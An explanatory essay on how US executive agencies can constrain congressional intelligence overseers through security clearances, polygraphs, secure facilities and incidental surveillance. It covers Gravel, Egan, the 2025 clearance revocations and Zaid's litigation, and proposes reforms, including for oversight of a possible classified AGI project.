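# Executive Leverage over Legislative Overseers through Clearances and Surveillance

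## What overseers of secret programs depend on the executive for

In legislative oversight of secret programs, elected representatives check what intelligence agencies, armed forces and other executive bodies do out of public view. In the United States, much of this work falls to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence (the Senate committee) and the House Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence (the House committee). "Overseer" here means the legislators, committees and employees who do this work.

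Overseers of highways or hospitals can visit the site, read the trade press and hire an outside expert, but overseers of a secret program can do little of this without help from the agency they are examining. The agency holds the records, has a say in who reads them, and often supplies the room and computer used to read them. The officials who investigate leaks work in the same branch of government as the agency. This arrangement can fail badly, as it did in 2014, when the CIA searched files of Senate committee staff who had been investigating its detention and interrogation program.

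### Who may read a secret

President Obama (2009) set the basic rules for classifying information in *Executive Order 13526 Classified National Security Information*. Officials mark information Confidential if they expect its unauthorized disclosure to damage national security, Secret if they expect serious damage, and Top Secret if they expect exceptionally grave damage. Only the president, the vice president, agency heads and officials with delegated authority may classify information in the first place. They may not classify it to conceal lawbreaking or spare an agency embarrassment, but nobody can enforce the order in court against the government. A person with lawful access to information who thinks an agency has classified it improperly can challenge the decision within that agency and then appeal to a panel of executive officials. The president can change the panel's rulings.

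The same order sets three conditions for reading classified material. An agency head or a designee must find the person eligible. The person must sign a nondisclosure agreement and must also have a "need to know", which the order defines as "a determination within the executive branch" that he or she requires that particular information for a lawful government task.

A security clearance makes a person eligible to see classified information, but it does not by itself give access to any particular file (Congressional Research Service, *Security Clearance Process*, 2023). An aide with a Top Secret clearance for work on missile budgets cannot use it to demand Top Secret cables about a foreign informant. An agency can therefore refuse to show an overseer a document without touching the overseer's clearance.

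Two further categories restrict access further. Sensitive compartmented information (SCI) is material about intelligence sources, methods and processes, which agencies hold in separate compartments, each with its own approval. A special access program is a classified program whose managers control a separate list of people allowed in. Under Obama's order, only six senior officials or their principal deputies may create one without the president's separate authorization, and they must keep the number of people with access "reasonably small". Even the executive's own inspectors can be nearly shut out. The Information Security Oversight Office monitors the whole classification system, but an agency head may limit the office's access to a special access program to its director and one colleague, or to the director alone if the program is extraordinarily sensitive.

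### Why a member needs cleared staff

Members of Congress need no clearance to see secrets. They have access by virtue of their elected office, and Congress has written the exemption into statute. A Justice Department regulation also exempts them (eCFR). The Congressional Research Service (2010) listed a clearance requirement for members among proposals for reform.

Members of Congress are exempt from vetting, but the Information Security Oversight Office takes the view that they "are not inherently authorized to receive all classified information" and must still have a need to know, the Congressional Research Service reports. Congress and the executive branch disagree about who decides that need. According to *A Primer on Congressional Staff Clearances*, by the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group in Washington, congressional rules leave the decision to the relevant congressional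 office, while the executive branch assigns it to the agency where the information originated. In practice the agency has the document, so Congress has to argue for access.

Staff have no exemption and need both a clearance and a signed nondisclosure agreement. Few of them are cleared. *Protection of Classified Information by Congress* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) sets out the current limits. A House member may have two cleared personal aides, neither of whom may hold access to sensitive compartmented information (SCI). A senator may also have two, or three if the senator sits on certain committees, such as Armed Services. Committee staff can obtain SCI access, but the committee chair decides which positions require a clearance. The Project On Government Oversight (POGO) counted 284 Senate staff with both a Top Secret clearance and SCI eligibility in April 2019, and found that only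 37 of the 100 senators had staff who could read SCI. By comparison, government employees and contractors held about 1.38 million Top Secret clearances later that year.

Congress imposed many of these ceilings on itself, so the executive is not solely responsible for the shortage. But according to POGO, the director of the CIA agreed with the Speaker of the House in the late 1970s to change the number of cleared personal aides, as part of a drive to reduce clearances across the government. The number of cleared people in the executive branch has since gone up.

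A member who has no cleared aide can attend a briefing and ask questions, but will struggle to check the answers. Checking them means comparing the briefer's account with the underlying cables, noticing conflicting dates, asking for missing attachments and following up a month later to see whether they have arrived. A legislator with a full calendar cannot do that across thousands of pages or hand the pages to an aide who lacks access, so the member has to rely on the agency's own summary of its conduct.

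Members of the Senate committee are better placed than most, because each chooses one committee employee with SCI access who answers to that member personally. POGO found no equivalent in the House. Even committee members may not be told about certain covert operations, because the executive may notify only the "Gang of Eight", which consists of the party leaders of both chambers and the senior member of each party on the two intelligence committees.

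### The points of dependence

Overseers depend on the executive first for clearances, which most of their other work requires. Each chamber has a security office, but these offices only help with the application, according to *The 411 on Congressional Security Clearances* (2023) from ClearanceJobs, a news and recruitment site for cleared workers. Executive agencies investigate the applicant and decide whether to grant eligibility. They can also withdraw it, as the executive conspicuously did in 2025.

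To make that decision, officials weigh an applicant's debts, drug use, foreign contacts, sexual behavior and psychological conditions, among other things. This creates a further dependence, because the executive then holds an intimate file on a person whose job is to scrutinize it. Some background investigations include a polygraph, which records bodily signs such as pulse and breathing while an examiner asks questions. The Congressional Research Service (2010) listed mandatory polygraphs and drug tests for congressional staff among the reforms then under discussion.

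Overseers can also depend on the executive for secure rooms and computers. House policy allows Top Secret material to be kept only in a room that meets an intelligence community standard for secure facilities, and both chambers follow Defense Department requirements for vaults. Congress runs such rooms itself, but it depends more on the executive when an agency declines to send its records to Capitol Hill and instead invites staff to read them on the agency's premises, on a computer that the agency's technicians administer. The staff's work product (their notes, drafts and search queries) is then stored on a system the agency controls.

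Prosecutors looking for the source of a leak can also seek communications records that the agency itself may not hold. Telephone companies, for example, have toll records, which show who called whom, when and for how long, but not what was said. Committee staff are natural suspects in a leak inquiry because they had access to the secret and talk to people outside the executive branch.

Intelligence agencies can collect an overseer's communications even when there has been no leak and the overseer is not suspected of anything. An agency that lawfully monitors a foreign official will also capture what others say to that official, including any senator or committee aide, which agencies call incidental collection. The executive may then have the content of a legislator's private discussions about a matter on which the legislator is challenging the executive.

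### Three effects on the overseer

These dependencies can damage oversight by reducing an overseer's capacity, deterring them, or revealing to the agency what they are investigating. A protection against one of these may do nothing to prevent the others.

Lost capacity is the easiest to see, as when a specialist cannot start work, a document does not arrive, or a computer fails. In fiscal year 2019, intelligence agencies took an average of 172 days to process the fastest 90 percent of Top Secret clearances, against a goal of 114, according to the Congressional Research Service. A delay of that length leaves a committee short of a person for nearly a quarter of a two-year Congress, whether the cause is malice or a backlog.

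Deterrence can affect overseers even while they have everything they need to do their work. An aide who expects to spend a career in national security knows that losing a clearance could end it. That aide may drop a question, soften a paragraph or avoid meeting a potential witness, even if no official has threatened anything. Deterrence of this kind is hard to prove because an unasked question leaves no record. It is also easy to exaggerate, because a committee that wrote a timid report may have had other reasons.

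When an agency learns what its overseers are looking for, it can prepare witnesses, rehearse a legal objection or work out which employee has been talking to the committee. A list of search terms or a run of calls to one former contractor may be enough. The staff may never find out, in which case the investigation loses its value even though they are unafraid and as able to work as before. Some disclosure is unavoidable, because overseers reveal their interest in a document by requesting it. The practical problem is what the agency learns beyond that by watching how they work.

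### The Speech or Debate Clause

The Speech or Debate Clause of the US Constitution is meant to protect members of Congress from intimidation. It provides that they "shall not be questioned in any other Place" for any speech or debate in either chamber. The clause names only senators and representatives, so the U.S. Supreme Court had to decide in *Gravel v. United States* (1972) whether it also covers their aides.

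On the night of June 29, 1971, Senator Mike Gravel of Alaska convened a subcommittee on public buildings and read aloud from the Pentagon Papers, a Top Secret history of decision-making on the Vietnam War. He placed all 47 volumes in the public record. Leonard Rodberg, who had joined his staff that day, helped him. When a federal grand jury investigating the release of the papers subpoenaed Rodberg, Gravel objected. The government argued that an aide had no constitutional protection.

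The Court rejected that argument. Justice Byron White, writing for five of the nine justices, described the Clause as a guarantee of debate "without intimidation or threats from the Executive Branch". He reasoned that modern legislators cannot do their work without assistants, so protecting only members would defeat the Clause's purpose. The Clause therefore covers an aide's conduct if it "would be a protected legislative act" had the member performed it, such as helping a senator prepare for and conduct a committee hearing.

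The same opinion limits the privilege in ways that matter just as much to an overseer. The privilege belongs to the member, who can waive it over the aide's objection. It does not excuse a crime committed while preparing for a hearing. It does not cover a member's efforts to cajole an agency over how it administers a law, nor did it cover Gravel's alleged arrangement with a private publisher. A grand jury may ask an aide about the source of classified documents if the questions do not implicate a legislative act. An executive leak inquiry can thus come very close to a committee's sources without violating the privilege.

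*Gravel* was also a case about questioning a witness. The Court did not decide whether an agency may deny a clearance to a troublesome aide, read the logs of a computer it lends to a committee, or obtain an aide's call records from a telephone company. The ruling's protection against prosecution and compelled testimony bears most directly on deterrence. The ruling does not give a committee cleared staff, and an agency can monitor a committee secretly without questioning anyone.

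### What each side can fairly claim

The executive has real secrets whose careless disclosure can expose an informant or show an adversary how to defeat a weapon, and each additional reader adds some risk. Members of Congress undergo no vetting, which strengthens the argument for vetting the people around them. Gravel's midnight reading shows that a determined legislator can make a Top Secret study public under the Constitution's protection. Congress itself told the president to establish the access procedures, in a provision that dates from 1994 and is now in the U.S. Code (2014), so the executive did not simply seize control of access.

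Congress must decide how much money a secret program gets, whether the law needs changing and whether officials have obeyed it. It cannot do this properly if the agency can choose who examines it or stop an examination it dislikes. Even an honest official has a conflict of interest when deciding whether an investigator needs to know about the official's own mistake. Congress can partly answer the charge that it is careless with secrets. The Congressional Research Service describes security manuals, compulsory training and investigations of suspected breaches in both chambers, with penalties ranging from a reprimand to dismissal.

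The need for secrecy justifies rules about who reads what and where, but it does not show that the agency under investigation should apply those rules alone. A committee's need for independence justifies letting it act without the agency's consent, though not letting it give secrets to anyone it likes. The hard cases are security measures that are reasonable in themselves but also give the agency leverage over the people checking it.

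### The case of a classified AGI project

A classified AGI project would be a secret effort, run or directed by a state, to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. Existing US secrecy rules would readily cover such a project. Obama's classification order lets officials classify scientific and technological matters that relate to national security, along with the capabilities and vulnerabilities of systems. It excludes basic research with no clear connection to national security, but executive officials would decide which research qualified for that exclusion. If they made the project a special access program, its managers would also control who could read the classified information.

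Part of the government's work on AI has already moved behind these barriers. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that the order of June 2, 2026 directs agencies to build a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models, and has the National Security Agency decide which models count as "covered frontier models". The order describes the framework as voluntary for developers and is far from a state AGI project. But a senator who wanted to know why the agency had left a model off the list would probably need an aide cleared by the executive, and the agency's agreement that the aide needed to see the test results.

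## Deciding who clears the committee's staff

### From request to read-in

A clearance for a congressional aide starts with a written request from the aide's employer. Senators write to the Director of Senate Security and House members write to the House Sergeant at Arms, according to a May 2026 Congressional Research Service report. For committee staff, the request must come from the chair. A minority member who wants a cleared expert on the committee's staff may therefore need the other party's cooperation before the executive branch receives any paperwork. A House committee can sponsor only people it already employs, so it must hire and pay a specialist before knowing whether that person will be allowed to read the relevant files.

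The chamber's security office processes the application and passes it to the executive branch. The applicant fills in a long questionnaire about past addresses, jobs, finances and foreign contacts, and investigators compare the answers with records and interviews. Some agencies add a polygraph. An adjudicator in an executive agency then decides whether the person is eligible for a clearance.

Judge Amir Ali quoted the governing standards in *Zaid v. Executive Office of the President* (2025), a ruling of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia about a lawyer's revoked clearance. A 1995 executive order requires an applicant's history to affirmatively show loyalty, trustworthiness, discretion and sound judgment, among other qualities. An older order allows a clearance only when it is "clearly consistent with the interests of the national security". The adjudicator predicts what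 someone might do under pressure, so an applicant can fail without having done anything wrong, and two careful adjudicators can disagree about the same file.

A cleared aide who needs SCI must then be read in to each compartment, which means the officials who control it explain its rules and have the aide sign an agreement.

The executive keeps checking people after it has cleared them. It used to reinvestigate clearance holders every several years, but it has been replacing those reviews with continuous vetting, in which automated systems check criminal, financial and other records for as long as a person holds a clearance. A new arrest or an unpaid debt produces an alert. The chambers add their own requirements, including annual refresher briefings and reports of foreign travel and foreign contacts. There is a good security reason for these checks, since someone with clean finances in 2020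 may owe a great deal of money by 2026. But they also mean that an official looking for a pretext does not have to wait years for the next review. The official can use a reported trip to reopen the question of an overseer's clearance in the week of a difficult hearing.

Either branch can take a clearance away. Both chambers list revocation among the penalties for staff who break security rules, and in the House the employing member or committee chair typically imposes the penalty. The executive can also revoke a clearance on its own initiative. Its ordinary procedures give the person notice, reasons and a chance to respond, but a congressional aide's legal right to them is doubtful. The relevant statute guarantees due process to "employees in the executive branch of Government". Representative Dave Min's bill, H.R. 4237, would change that phrase to "individuals", according to LegisTrack's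 summary of the *Stopping Executive Clearance Unfair Revocation Efforts Act*. The proposed change suggests that the current guarantee does not cover congressional staff. A draft of the *SECURE Act* (2025), published by Min's office, would also require the government to report its reasons for each denial or termination and the outcome of any appeal.

### The limits Congress sets itself

The House allows each member at most two cleared personal aides, neither with SCI access, and the Congressional Research Service describes several other restrictions. An aide who splits time between a member and a committee counts as personal staff and so falls under the same limits. The House does not process clearance requests during the last year of a retiring member's term. House staff are also ineligible for interim clearances, which give temporary access while the investigation continues.

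The Senate allows somewhat more cleared staff than the House. Senators may have a third cleared aide if they serve on Armed Services, Foreign Relations, Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, or the appropriations subcommittees that fund defense and diplomacy. Each senator may also have one cleared system administrator and one fellow or detailee from the executive branch who holds a clearance through their home agency. The majority or minority leader can waive the limits. Both chambers say they want to keep staff clearances to "the absolute minimum required" for official business.

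Either chamber could loosen these rules without the president's signature. A pending House resolution would loosen them slightly by excluding from the count some military personnel who already hold Defense Department clearances. But more slots would only produce more applications, because the executive would still adjudicate them and approve SCI access. The limits also serve sensible purposes besides reducing the risk of leaks. The rule about retiring members, for example, keeps investigators from spending months on an aide who is about to leave. The ban on interim clearances causes more trouble for an oversight committee, because it removes the quickest way to fill a sudden vacancy.

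The numerical caps apply to personal offices, and the Congressional Research Service describes no equivalent for committees. A chair who wants four cleared AI specialists can therefore ask for four, if the budget allows. However, the House intelligence committee's own rules let the executive ask it to limit what nonmembers and staff see of its classified holdings.

### The revocations of August 2025

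On August 19, 2025, Tulsi Gabbard, then Director of National Intelligence, announced that she had revoked the clearances of 37 current and former officials. The administration had already revoked other groups' clearances that year. On his first day back in office, President Trump revoked those of 51 former intelligence officials who had signed a 2020 letter about Hunter Biden's emails, according to Axios' *Trump administration revokes security clearances of 37 U.S. officials* (2025). Gabbard's list also included people who worked for Congress.

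Her memo gave four grounds: politicizing or weaponizing intelligence, failing to safeguard classified information, failing to follow professional analytic standards, and other conduct "detrimental to the trust and confidence" that access requires. She said the 37 had engaged in some or all of these but did not say who had done what. *Continuing purge, Gabbard revokes security clearances of 37 current, former officials* (Miller, Nakashima and Strobel) found that more than two dozen of them had signed a 2019 letter supporting the impeachment inquiry into Trump's dealings with Ukraine. Several people on the list no longer used a clearance, and one former official told the reporters he had not held one since 2021.

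One of the congressional aides was Maher Bitar, national security adviser to Senator Adam Schiff, who had led the House committee during Trump's first impeachment. The Washington Times (2025) identified another as Thomas West, a staff member of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee. Laura Loomer, a right-wing activist, had publicly complained that Schiff employed Bitar, according to The Hill's *Gabbard strips security clearances of 37 intelligence officials*. Three weeks before the revocations, she had circulated the 2019 letter and called for the signers to lose their clearances.

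Gabbard defended the decision on social media by calling a clearance "a privilege, not a right", according to North Shore News' *Trump administration revokes security clearances of 37 current and former government officials*. Her aide Alexa Henning argued that people who politicize intelligence for partisan purposes should not have access to the country's most sensitive matters. That argument has some force if the person concerned did so. The Washington Times reported a more specific allegation against Bitar from unnamed intelligence sources, who said he attended a National Security Council meeting in December 2016 at which officials allegedly settled the conclusions of an assessment of Russian election interference before anyone drafted it. Gabbard's memo did not make that accusation, and an aide cannot rebut an anonymous newspaper account through a clearance appeal.

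Senator Mark Warner, the Senate committee's vice chairman, called the revocations "a reckless abuse of the security clearance process" (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2025). On September 8, the twelve Democrats on the House committee sent Gabbard seven questions and asked for written answers by September 19 (House Intelligence Committee Democrats, 2025). They asked for the evidence against each person, who had directed each inquiry, whether the usual adjudicators had taken part, and whether those affected had received notice and a chance to appeal. They wrote that the presence of at least two congressional employees on the list raised "serious separation of powers concerns". Another person on the list had led the National Security Agency's work on AI.

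The letter was not accompanied by a subpoena, and the committee's Republican chairman received a copy but did not sign it. The House minority could ask Gabbard for her reasons but could not compel her to give them. Harry Hannah, who was on the list and had worked in the intelligence community for 41 years, wrote in August 2026 that he still did not know what he had supposedly done wrong. In *Purged by Tweet*, Hannah (2026) says he learned of the revocation from a friend's email and believes it was meant to frighten people still in government into silence. Whatever the motive, an unexplained public list can deter other aides, because they cannot tell which conduct would put them on the next one.

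### What *Egan* decided

Government lawyers defending a revocation usually begin with *Department of the Navy v. Egan*, which the Supreme Court decided in 1988. A worker at a naval facility lost his job because the Navy had denied him a required clearance over his criminal record. The Navy had followed its standard procedures and let him respond. He appealed his dismissal to the Merit Systems Protection Board, which reviews the firing of federal employees, and the Court had to decide whether the Board could also reconsider the clearance decision.

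The Supreme Court ruled that an outside body could not review the merits of an agency's clearance decision. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, the justices tied control of national security information to the president's constitutional powers and said that nobody has a right to a clearance. They also reasoned that a clearance decision is an expert prediction about one person, and that an outside body without that expertise cannot sensibly decide whether the agency should have made the prediction with confidence.

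The justices had described the question before them as narrow, and they left the executive subject to some review. The Board could still check whether the agency had denied a clearance, whether the job required one, and whether the worker had received the required procedural protections. In its *Egan* brief, the government accepted that the Board could overturn a decision if the agency had failed to give notice, reasons or a chance to respond.

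The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, later had to decide which lawsuits *Egan* barred. In *Greenberg* (1993), employees said that questions in the clearance process violated their privacy and their right against self-incrimination. The court agreed to hear the claim because it concerned how the government gathered information rather than whether a particular employee deserved a clearance. In *Rattigan* (2012), the court allowed a discrimination claim that an FBI employee had triggered a security review by knowingly supplying false information. It said that *Egan* protects the judgments of trained security staff but does not extend to everyone who sends them a report. That distinction would matter to an overseer whose clearance is reviewed because of a false tip from the agency under investigation.

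In a later case, *Lee*, the same court refused to hear constitutional challenges to the reasons for an individual revocation. It said judges had no workable standard for reviewing such reasons, "at least absent congressional action to restrict executive discretion in this area". The court was inviting Congress to legislate, or at least leaving open the possibility that a statute would change the answer.

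### Zaid's case

Mark Zaid, a Washington lawyer who represents intelligence officers and whistleblowers, had held a security clearance for more than two decades before the government revoked it. His clients included the intelligence official whose 2019 complaint led to Trump's first impeachment. In February 2025 he sued the government on behalf of FBI employees who had investigated the January 6 attack on the Capitol. On March 22, Trump listed him among people whose access to classified information was "no longer in the national interest" and ordered agencies to revoke any clearances they held. The agencies revoked Zaid's without investigating or hearing from him.

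On December 23, 2025, Judge Ali ordered the government to restore Zaid's clearance while the case continued. The government admitted that Zaid had received no individual process. Ali treated the case as a challenge to how the clearance was revoked, which courts may review under *Greenberg*. He noted that Trump's memorandum did not mention national security, and that courts consider the "national interest" a much vaguer idea. On the evidence before him, he found that Zaid's work for clients opposing the government was the sole reason for the revocation. He concluded that Zaid would probably succeed on his claims about free speech, due process and his clients' right to choose their lawyer.

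The ruling is strong against a president who skips the process, but much less useful against an official who follows it and reaches the result the president wanted, because *Lee* then protects the decision. The government seems to have understood this. Law360's *Zaid v. Executive Office of the President et al* records that in January 2026 the government said it would obey the order, but left open the possibility that agencies would revoke the clearance again for new reasons.

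The Justice Department appealed, arguing in a February brief that the executive alone decides who may see sensitive material, according to the Washington Examiner's *Judge overstepped by ordering Mark Zaid's security clearance restored* (2026). The D.C. Circuit heard the case on May 14 together with appeals involving four law firms. Trump's orders against those firms included suspending their lawyers' clearances, but district judges had blocked the orders, the Associated Press reported in *Law firms urge appeals court to keep blocking Trump's sanctions against them* (2026). Much of the argument in Zaid's case was about whether a court could review the revocation at all, according to Law & Crime's *Whistleblower attorney targeted by Trump appears before DC Circuit*.

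Judge Cornelia Pillard tested the government's position with a hypothetical in which a Democratic president revoked the clearance of every lawyer who represented a Republican. The government's lawyer, Abhishek Kambli, agreed that no court could review the decision and said the remedies were impeachment, elections and a change in the law, as Law & Crime reported in *Trump DOJ stuns opponent with defense of law firm executive orders*. Applied to committee aides, the government's position would let a president disqualify a committee's whole expert staff at once, without court review.

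In June 2026, the Knight Institute's page on *Zaid v. Executive Office of the President* listed the appeal as awaiting decision. In November, Paul Clement, who represents the law firms, still described the D.C. Circuit's opinion in their case as pending and said the losing side might take the case to the Supreme Court, according to Simson (2026), in *Law Firm Exec Order Case Could Go To High Court*. Zaid regained his access in January and was preparing a wider suit for other people whose clearances the administration had revoked. Military Times' *Former Air Force secretary to join others in lawsuit against White House* (2026) reported that Frank Kendall, a former Air Force secretary, would join the suit. Kendall's case could be harder than Zaid's because the Pentagon has accused him of disclosing classified information about Air Force One. He denies it, and Zaid says the Pentagon has not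 identified the information.

Other courts have been less receptive to retaliation claims. In April 2026 the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin, ruled against a former Homeland Security worker who said officials had stalled his clearance because he had complained of disability discrimination. Bloomberg Law's *Former DHS Worker's Appeal of Security Clearance Review Denied* (2026) reports that the judges relied on *Egan*. They called it a "nonjurisdictional limit", meaning that it restricts what a court may decide without removing the court's power over the case.

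None of these cases involved a congressional aide. Someone on Gabbard's list could argue, as Zaid did, that no adjudicator had examined their individual case, and could add that public accusations of misconduct had damaged their reputation. But Gabbard cited failures to safeguard classified information, which sounds more like a security judgment than Trump's "national interest" did. The free speech claim would also be less familiar, because Zaid was petitioning courts and agencies for his clients. An aide would have to show that work done for a senator counts as the aide's own protected speech, or else rely on a separation-of-powers argument that Ali had no reason to consider.

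### What losing one specialist costs

Suppose a committee has 12 cleared employees, two of whom are AI specialists, and an agency revokes one specialist's clearance. The committee loses about 8 percent of its cleared staff but half of the cleared specialists who can check technical claims. The loss may be greater within a particular compartment. If that employee was the only specialist read in to the program that tests new models, nobody left on the staff can both see the results and understand them.

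How long this lasts depends mostly on how quickly the committee can clear a replacement. In fiscal year 2019, the intelligence agencies averaged 172 days on the fastest 90 percent of Top Secret cases. That figure is only a rough guide to the wait in 2026, because it is old and excludes the slowest tenth of cases. The estimates below assume that the committee needs 60 days to recruit someone and another 14 to read them in. They also include 180 days for a possible administrative appeal. According to PolicyRisk, a site that summarizes legislation, 180 days is the average target in a pending Senate bill on clearances, so it does not show how long appeals take today.

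| What the committee or the specialist does | Days with one specialist | Share of a two-year Congress |
|---|---|---|
| Puts forward a replacement already on the payroll, who needs only the 172-day clearance | 172 | 24% |
| Recruits a replacement, with agencies meeting their old goal of 114 days | 188 | 26% |
| Recruits a replacement, with agencies taking 172 days | 246 | 34% |
| Sues and wins an injunction as fast as Zaid did after Trump's order | 276 | 38% |
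| Waits for a 180-day appeal, loses it, then recruits | 426 | 58% |

In the middle case, the committee loses half its technical capacity for eight months. If the revocation comes in the spring of a Congress's second year, the replacement may not start work until the next Congress begins. The last row shows why a committee should start recruiting at once, even if it expects the specialist to win the appeal. A House committee will also be paying a replacement who cannot yet read the material, because interim clearances are not available there.

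The committee could cover the gap by borrowing a cleared expert from the executive. That would restore some knowledge quickly, but the expert would normally expect to return to an executive agency, perhaps the one under examination. Borrowing from a national laboratory or an agency with no stake in the program would be safer.

An agency can do almost as much damage by leaving a replacement's clearance application pending as by revoking a clearance. The position stays vacant, and the committee has no decision to appeal. The delay may be due to a real backlog, and the committee will struggle to tell whether it is deliberate.

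### Who could make the decision instead

Two cases are useful for testing any alternative. In one, a director wants to remove a troublesome aide, and in the other, a foreign intelligence service has recruited an aide. A rule that handles one case well can easily fail in the other.

**Leaving the decision with the executive** keeps the present system, which is designed to guard against an aide recruited by a foreign service. Executive agencies have trained investigators and apply the same standard to congressional staff as to everyone else who reads their secrets. They may also have evidence they cannot easily share, such as an intercepted message in which a foreign officer discusses the aide. They have a direct stake in the decision too, because an aide who gives away an informant's name may get one of their informants killed. However, the system offers little protection against a vindictive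 director, who can act before giving a reason and may never give one. The events of 2025 showed that this can happen to congressional staff as well as to former officials.

The committee could decide who is cleared after consulting the executive. Senate Resolution 400, which created the Senate Intelligence Committee in 1976, already requires the committee's employees to have an appropriate clearance "as determined by such committee in consultation with the Director of National Intelligence". On an ordinary reading, the committee must listen to the director but may then disagree.

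The clause governs only the classified information that the committee gives to its own employees. If the committee cleared an aide over the director's objection, the aide could read papers in the committee's vault, but the resolution does not require the CIA to let the aide into its building or to send the committee any more documents. A resolution passed by one chamber cannot impose that duty on the executive. That would take a statute, which the president might challenge in court. The clause also applies only to the Senate committee's staff, so it would not have protected Bitar, who worked in a senator's personal office, or West, who worked for the Foreign Relations Committee.

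The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which oversaw the nuclear program until 1977, is a partial precedent for giving overseers more authority over secrets. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 let it classify information that originated within the committee, using the executive's standards. But deciding how secret its own papers were is different from deciding who could read an agency's, so this power does not show that the committee cleared its own staff.

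Committee adjudication would stop a hostile director from choosing the committee's employees. It would also give the decision to politicians, who might want to keep a valued aide or refuse to clear the minority's expert. The committee would still need the executive to investigate applicants unless it hired its own investigators. Congress can also misjudge people it trusts with secrets. James Wolfe, the Senate committee's former security director, pleaded guilty in 2018 to lying to the FBI during a leak inquiry.

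**A joint or independent panel could make the decision.** The Director of National Intelligence might appoint one member, the committee's chair and vice chair together a second, and those two members a retired judge as the third. Neither branch could then remove or keep an aide by itself. The panel could read the intercepted message that the agency would not show the committee, and could notice if the file contained only a political grievance.

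The practical difficulty is that either side could stall the panel by leaving a seat empty. The director would have a reason to do so if an aide loses access until the panel rules, and the committee would if the aide keeps it. A statute could let the remaining members decide when one side misses a deadline to appoint, but this would not help if the agency refused to honor their ruling. The constitutional objection is also stronger here than for a review of procedure, because the panel would be predicting whether a person can be trusted, a judgment *Egan* associated with the president's authority. *Egan* did not decide whether Congress could create such a panel, so the panel's designers would have to expect years of litigation.

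**The executive could keep deciding clearances, but with deadlines, stated reasons and an outside appeal.** Senators Warner and Susan Collins have proposed much of this in S. 1959, the Integrity in Security Clearance Determinations Act. Their bill would require agencies to base decisions on published criteria and would forbid revoking clearances as political retaliation or as punishment for exercising constitutional rights, according to the Office of Senator Mark Warner (2025). According to PolicyRisk, a person could appeal to a three-person agency panel and then to a higher panel under the Security Executive Agent, the official who sets government-wide clearance policy. Someone who won could get their old position back and up to $300,000 in compensation, and agencies would publish outcomes and reasons, according to Quiver Quantitative. PolicySoup's *S. 1959 (119th)* lists the bill as still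 before the Senate committee in June 2026.

The bill has two serious gaps as a protection for congressional staff. According to PolicyRisk, it covers most current and former agency personnel whose jobs need classified access, which does not obviously include a senator's aides. The appeal also stays within the executive branch. The Security Executive Agent is the Director of National Intelligence, so an aide whom the director had removed would appeal to a panel within the director's own system.

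With both gaps fixed, which is possible, the fourth design looks like the best choice for a new oversight body. Agencies would keep the investigation and the first decision, where their expertise is most useful. Congressional staff would have the right to written reasons and to an appeal before people the director did not appoint. The *Lee* decision suggests that courts may treat a clearance dispute differently once Congress has supplied a standard, and Kambli himself named a change in the law as a proper remedy. The government might still argue that the Constitution bars an outsider from overruling the agency. A weaker version would be easier to defend under *Egan* and *Greenberg*. In that version, the outside panel could cancel a revocation for missing reasons or a forbidden motive and send it back for a new decision, but this would not protect an aide from an official who invents a plausible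 security reason and documents it well.

The rule on access during an appeal would matter more to the committee than almost anything else in the statute. In the staffing example, a 180-day appeal during which the specialist cannot work does nearly as much harm as a final revocation. The aide should therefore keep access until the panel rules, unless the agency head certifies an urgent danger. The agency head would then have to show the evidence to the committee's chair and vice chair within, say, two days, and the panel could have ten days to confirm or end the suspension. This exception would immediately cut off an aide recruited as a spy, while the evidence requirement would let the chair and vice chair check whether the agency head was acting on a grudge.

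New applications need a deadline too. If the agency has not decided within a fixed period, the statute could require it to explain the delay in writing and give the applicant interim access to material below the most sensitive compartments. The House would first have to lift its ban on interim clearances. Automatic approval would be simpler, but some applicants would then be cleared only because the government had a backlog.

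## Deciding whether overseers can be asked to take a polygraph

Some intelligence agencies want a polygraph as well as a background investigation before they let anyone into their most closely held programs. If an agency could demand a polygraph from committee staff, it could question its overseers about their conduct and contacts, then decide whether to believe them.

### What a polygraph measures

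A polygraph examiner infers whether a person was lying from charts of pulse, breathing and electrical changes in the skin. The inference is shaky because no bodily response occurs only when people lie. *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), a National Research Council review of the science for the US government, explains that fear of being disbelieved can produce the same responses as lying in a truthful person. It also cites evidence that truthful people may react like liars when others already think they are guilty. An aide whose committee has spent a year fighting an agency might well expect that agency's examiner to be suspicious.

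An examiner investigating a known event can ask a specific question, such as "Did you take the file home yesterday?", and both people know what a truthful answer would be. In screening there is no known event, so the examiner has to ask something general, such as whether the person has ever revealed classified information to someone unauthorized. The council found no agency with clear and stable criteria for judging answers to such questions.

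Committee aides would find that second question especially hard to answer. Their job involves discussing secrets, and Congress and the executive disagree about who decides whether a person has a need to know. An aide who once described a program to a cleared colleague could honestly be unsure whether the agency would call that an unauthorized disclosure.

### The FBI inquiry of 2002

In 2002 the Senate and House intelligence committees were jointly investigating why the FBI and other agencies had failed to prevent the September 11 attacks. That June, Lieutenant General Michael Hayden, director of the National Security Agency, told them in a closed session about two Arabic messages his agency had intercepted shortly before the attacks but translated only afterwards. One reportedly contained the phrase "Tomorrow is zero hour" and the other "The match is about to begin". The next day CNN aired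 a report on his testimony, according to Roll Call's *Leaks Probe Evaporates*. Journalists had already reported that the messages existed, but the new report infuriated the White House.

Vice President Dick Cheney called the committees' chairmen, Senator Bob Graham and Representative Porter Goss, to complain, Guggenheim (2002) reported for the Associated Press. The chairmen then asked Attorney General John Ashcroft to investigate. They could instead have gone to the ethics committees, which handled such inquiries under both chambers' rules. When reporters asked Goss whether lawmakers would submit to interviews and polygraphs, he said they would "cooperate with the FBI in any way possible", according to CBS News' *No Lie*.

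FBI agents questioned nearly all of the committees' 37 members and asked many of them whether they would take a polygraph. Most said they would refuse, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawmaker Polygraphs Sought in Leak Probe*. They said that the Constitution separates the legislature from the executive and that the test is unreliable. Senator Richard Shelby, the senior Republican on the Senate committee, said party leaders had also advised members against it. Representative Nancy Pelosi would accept questioning under oath but not a polygraph. Representative Saxby Chambliss said he would take one if it helped stop the leaks.

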